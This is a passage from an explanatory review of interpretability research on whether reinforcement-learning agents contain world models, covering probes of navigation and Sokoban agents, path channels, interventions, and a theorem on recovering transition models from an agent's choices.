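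| Agent | Journeys completed | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, from a 2021 study | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero.

The blind agent used its memory. When it could remember only the latest step, it almost never reached the goal, and it did better with longer memories, up to about 1,000 steps. Agents trained from the start with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than agents with no limit, which suggests that the first agent did not do badly simply because it was unused to a shortened memory.

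To see what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from it. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network led along the same path. Some of the detail probably came from the drawing network. For example, when the agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that drawing unvisited places also requires knowledge of what buildings are usually like.

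They then trained a second agent of the same design to repeat each journey from the start, using the first agent's final memory. This training did not change the first agent. The second agent reached a path efficiency of 85.0%. Second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, scored 13 points lower on efficiency and 4 points lower on success.

These controls matter because 85.0% is 22 points above the first agent's own efficiency, and the contents of the memory account for only about 13 of those points. Part of the rest arises because the researchers left out the journeys that the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's average to about 66%.

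The second agent did equally well on the return journey, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited. These shortcuts are good evidence for a map, because removing loops from the first agent's path could not have produced them. Loop removal may explain some of the other shorter paths, since the memory does not retain detours.

The evidence that the first agent used this map is weaker, because the second agent learned its own way to read the memory and the first may have relied on only part of it. A direct test would change the remembered position of a wall during the first agent's journey and check whether the agent took the predicted detour.

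Good navigation does not guarantee that an agent has a map either. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there, and completed every journey in that building but none elsewhere. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memory of agents with a depth camera, and suspect that vision allows simpler solutions.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

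In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without being given a model of it. Each of the three layers in its recurrent network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

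The researchers trained linear probes on those 32 numbers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the information needed for the predictions. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn over the board. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving.

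To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. Each figure below is an average over five sets of vectors, each tested on 200 levels.

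| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked much better, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the map. The random vectors also worked surprisingly often, perhaps because anything that disrupts the short route leaves only the long one. Their results varied widely, so a comparison with only one random vector could have been misleading. For the agent's route in layer 3, their mean success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels.

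### Accurate probes that barely change behaviour

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on an agent of the same design but tested them on ordinary difficult levels. They changed the network's activity by the smallest amount that gave the probe a chosen output, then checked whether the agent acted accordingly. The table compares each probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the success of these interventions.

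| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, the best-case measure counts a success if the agent accepts any of the three alternative directions. The researchers added this measure because the agent seldom pushes a box where it would get stuck.

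The probe for the next box is similar to the corridor example. It predicts fairly well, but intervening with it has little effect on the agent's behaviour. However, a failed intervention does not prove that the agent ignores the information. The researchers changed the activity at only one square, and suggest that the other squares still contained the old plan. Bush and colleagues changed many squares in simpler levels and steered the agent's path more than 90% of the time.

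### Plans in single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and labelled 59 as path channels, which together hold the planned moves. Many of these stand for a single direction. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

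The experiment tested the labels by erasing what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute that information from the current view. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

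They also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action. The table repeats the best-case probe scores from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers changed | Successful interventions |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
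| Channels for the next action, over the whole board | 99.7% |

The channels' advantage is only 3.8 points for boxes, where the margins of error of the two scores overlap, but it is much larger for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The comparison may not be exact, because the probe tests used hard levels and the later study mostly used medium ones. The channels for the next action have the highest scores in the table but are the weakest evidence for a map, because they lie just before the output and changing them is almost the same as choosing the action.

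Sparse factorisation did no better than the network's own channels. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 32 channels of each square, and every readable feature they found already had a matching channel. For the agent's next move, the SAE features' F1 scores averaged 5.9 points below the channels'. For the positions of the targets, the two were almost equal, at 98.0% and 97.8%. The researchers compared only how well the features and channels predicted, not the effects of intervening on them. The result makes sense because this network's gates act on each channel separately, so the channels are preferred axes, as in the CoinRun network.

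The later study also gives the best evidence that the plan is organised as a map. The weights between path channels extend a plan from one square to the next in the direction of the move. Other weights let the plan turn a corner, and negative activity at walls stops it. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, although it reads where the walls are from the board at every step. When the researchers made the negative activity at obstacles positive, the neighbouring part of a failed plan persisted in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

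Knowing the mechanism, the researchers predicted that the agent would take whichever path connected first, even if it was longer. In one level, they wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer path. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. This was only one level, but anyone assuming that the agent takes the shortest path would have predicted the first result wrongly. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

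### Recovering a model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worked from the agent's choices instead of its features. They proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They also proved that anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can recover this model.

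The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice for the same history and goal.
- It accepts goals that consist of up to n subgoals in order, and goals that offer a choice between several such sequences.
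- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

To recover the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the analyst has the agent choose between two goals. In ten tries of the action, it can aim to land in s′ at most r times, or more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so that move reveals the agent's choice. Suppose the true probability is 0.3. For r = 2, the chance of landing in s′ at most twice is 38%, so a perfect agent picks "more than 2". For r = 3, the chance of landing there at most three times is 65%, so it picks "at most 3". From the switch at r = 3, the analyst infers that the probability is about 3/10. More tries give a finer estimate but require longer goals.

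For an imperfect agent, the switch may come a little early or late. Writing P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The upper bound on the error shrinks as the agent can handle longer goals, and grows as it fails more often. It is largest for transitions that happen about half the time. For a transition probability of 0.5 and an agent that always achieves the best possible chance of success, the bound is 0.10 with 51 subgoals and 0.05 with 201. For very rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about them.

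Richens and colleagues also proved that the requirement of long goals is essential, because nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed some long goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half.

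The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it does not show where in the features the model lies. Agents with different codes can make the same choices, as in the five-state world, and the analyst would recover the same model from each. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions, although no entry in it represents a transition probability. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

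The original theorem also doesn't cover the agents described above. The blind agents cannot see the walls, and each of their goals has only one step. The Sokoban agent always has the same goal, so an analyst cannot offer it the bets the theorem requires.

### A test for one factor

An analyst can test directly whether the agent uses a factor. The approximation X ≈ ΦH splits the agent's features in state s into one part per factor, and the part for factor k is Φ(s, k) times row k of H. The analyst can remove the factor by subtracting this part wherever the agent computes the features, or strengthen it by adding more of row k. Before making either change, the analyst writes down which routes should change and which should not.

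The four-room world with one state per room gives a small example. Suppose the agent uses the successor representation of the random walk and always moves to the adjoining room with the higher value. From the north-west room to a goal in the south-east, both routes are equally good, since the rooms on the way are each worth 1.96. Suppose the agent settles ties in favour of the north-east. With one factor per room, silencing the north-east factor reduces that room's value to zero. The analyst can then make three predictions:

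- From the north-west to the south-east, the agent will go through the south-west instead.
- From the south-east to the north-west, it will also go through the south-west.
- From the north-west to the south-west, its route will not change.

All three are correct in this example. Suppose the analyst subtracts a random vector of the same length from the features of the north-east room. The subtraction is as likely to raise the room's value for a given goal as to lower it, so it produces the first predicted change half the time and both predicted changes a quarter of the time. Testing many routes, including some that should stay the same, makes a chance match much less likely.

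The analyst should compare the factor with many random directions, because the random vectors in Sokoban varied so much. With 99 of them, a factor no better than a random direction would have only a 1% chance of matching more predictions than all the others. In a large network, most random directions may have little effect because the activity hardly ever varies along them, so the analyst should also silence other factors, scaled to the same length. The changes should stay within the range of the agent's own activity, for the reason given in the corridor example. If silencing the factor has no effect, other features may still carry the same information, as the edits to the CoinRun network suggested.

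As with the clamped robot features, a factor that passes the test need not be a separate unit of the agent's map. In the five-state world, suppose each state in room B gives a reward of 1 and the analyst silences the room B factor in state 1. The value is predicted to stay at 2.31 with Φ = A, where there is nothing to subtract, and to fall to 0 with Φ = AC. Both predictions come true in any agent that computes values as a weighted sum of its features, because the two factorisations remove different things. To choose between them, the analyst would need to find a later step in the network that treats the parts of one factorisation separately, as the gates of the Sokoban network do with its channels.
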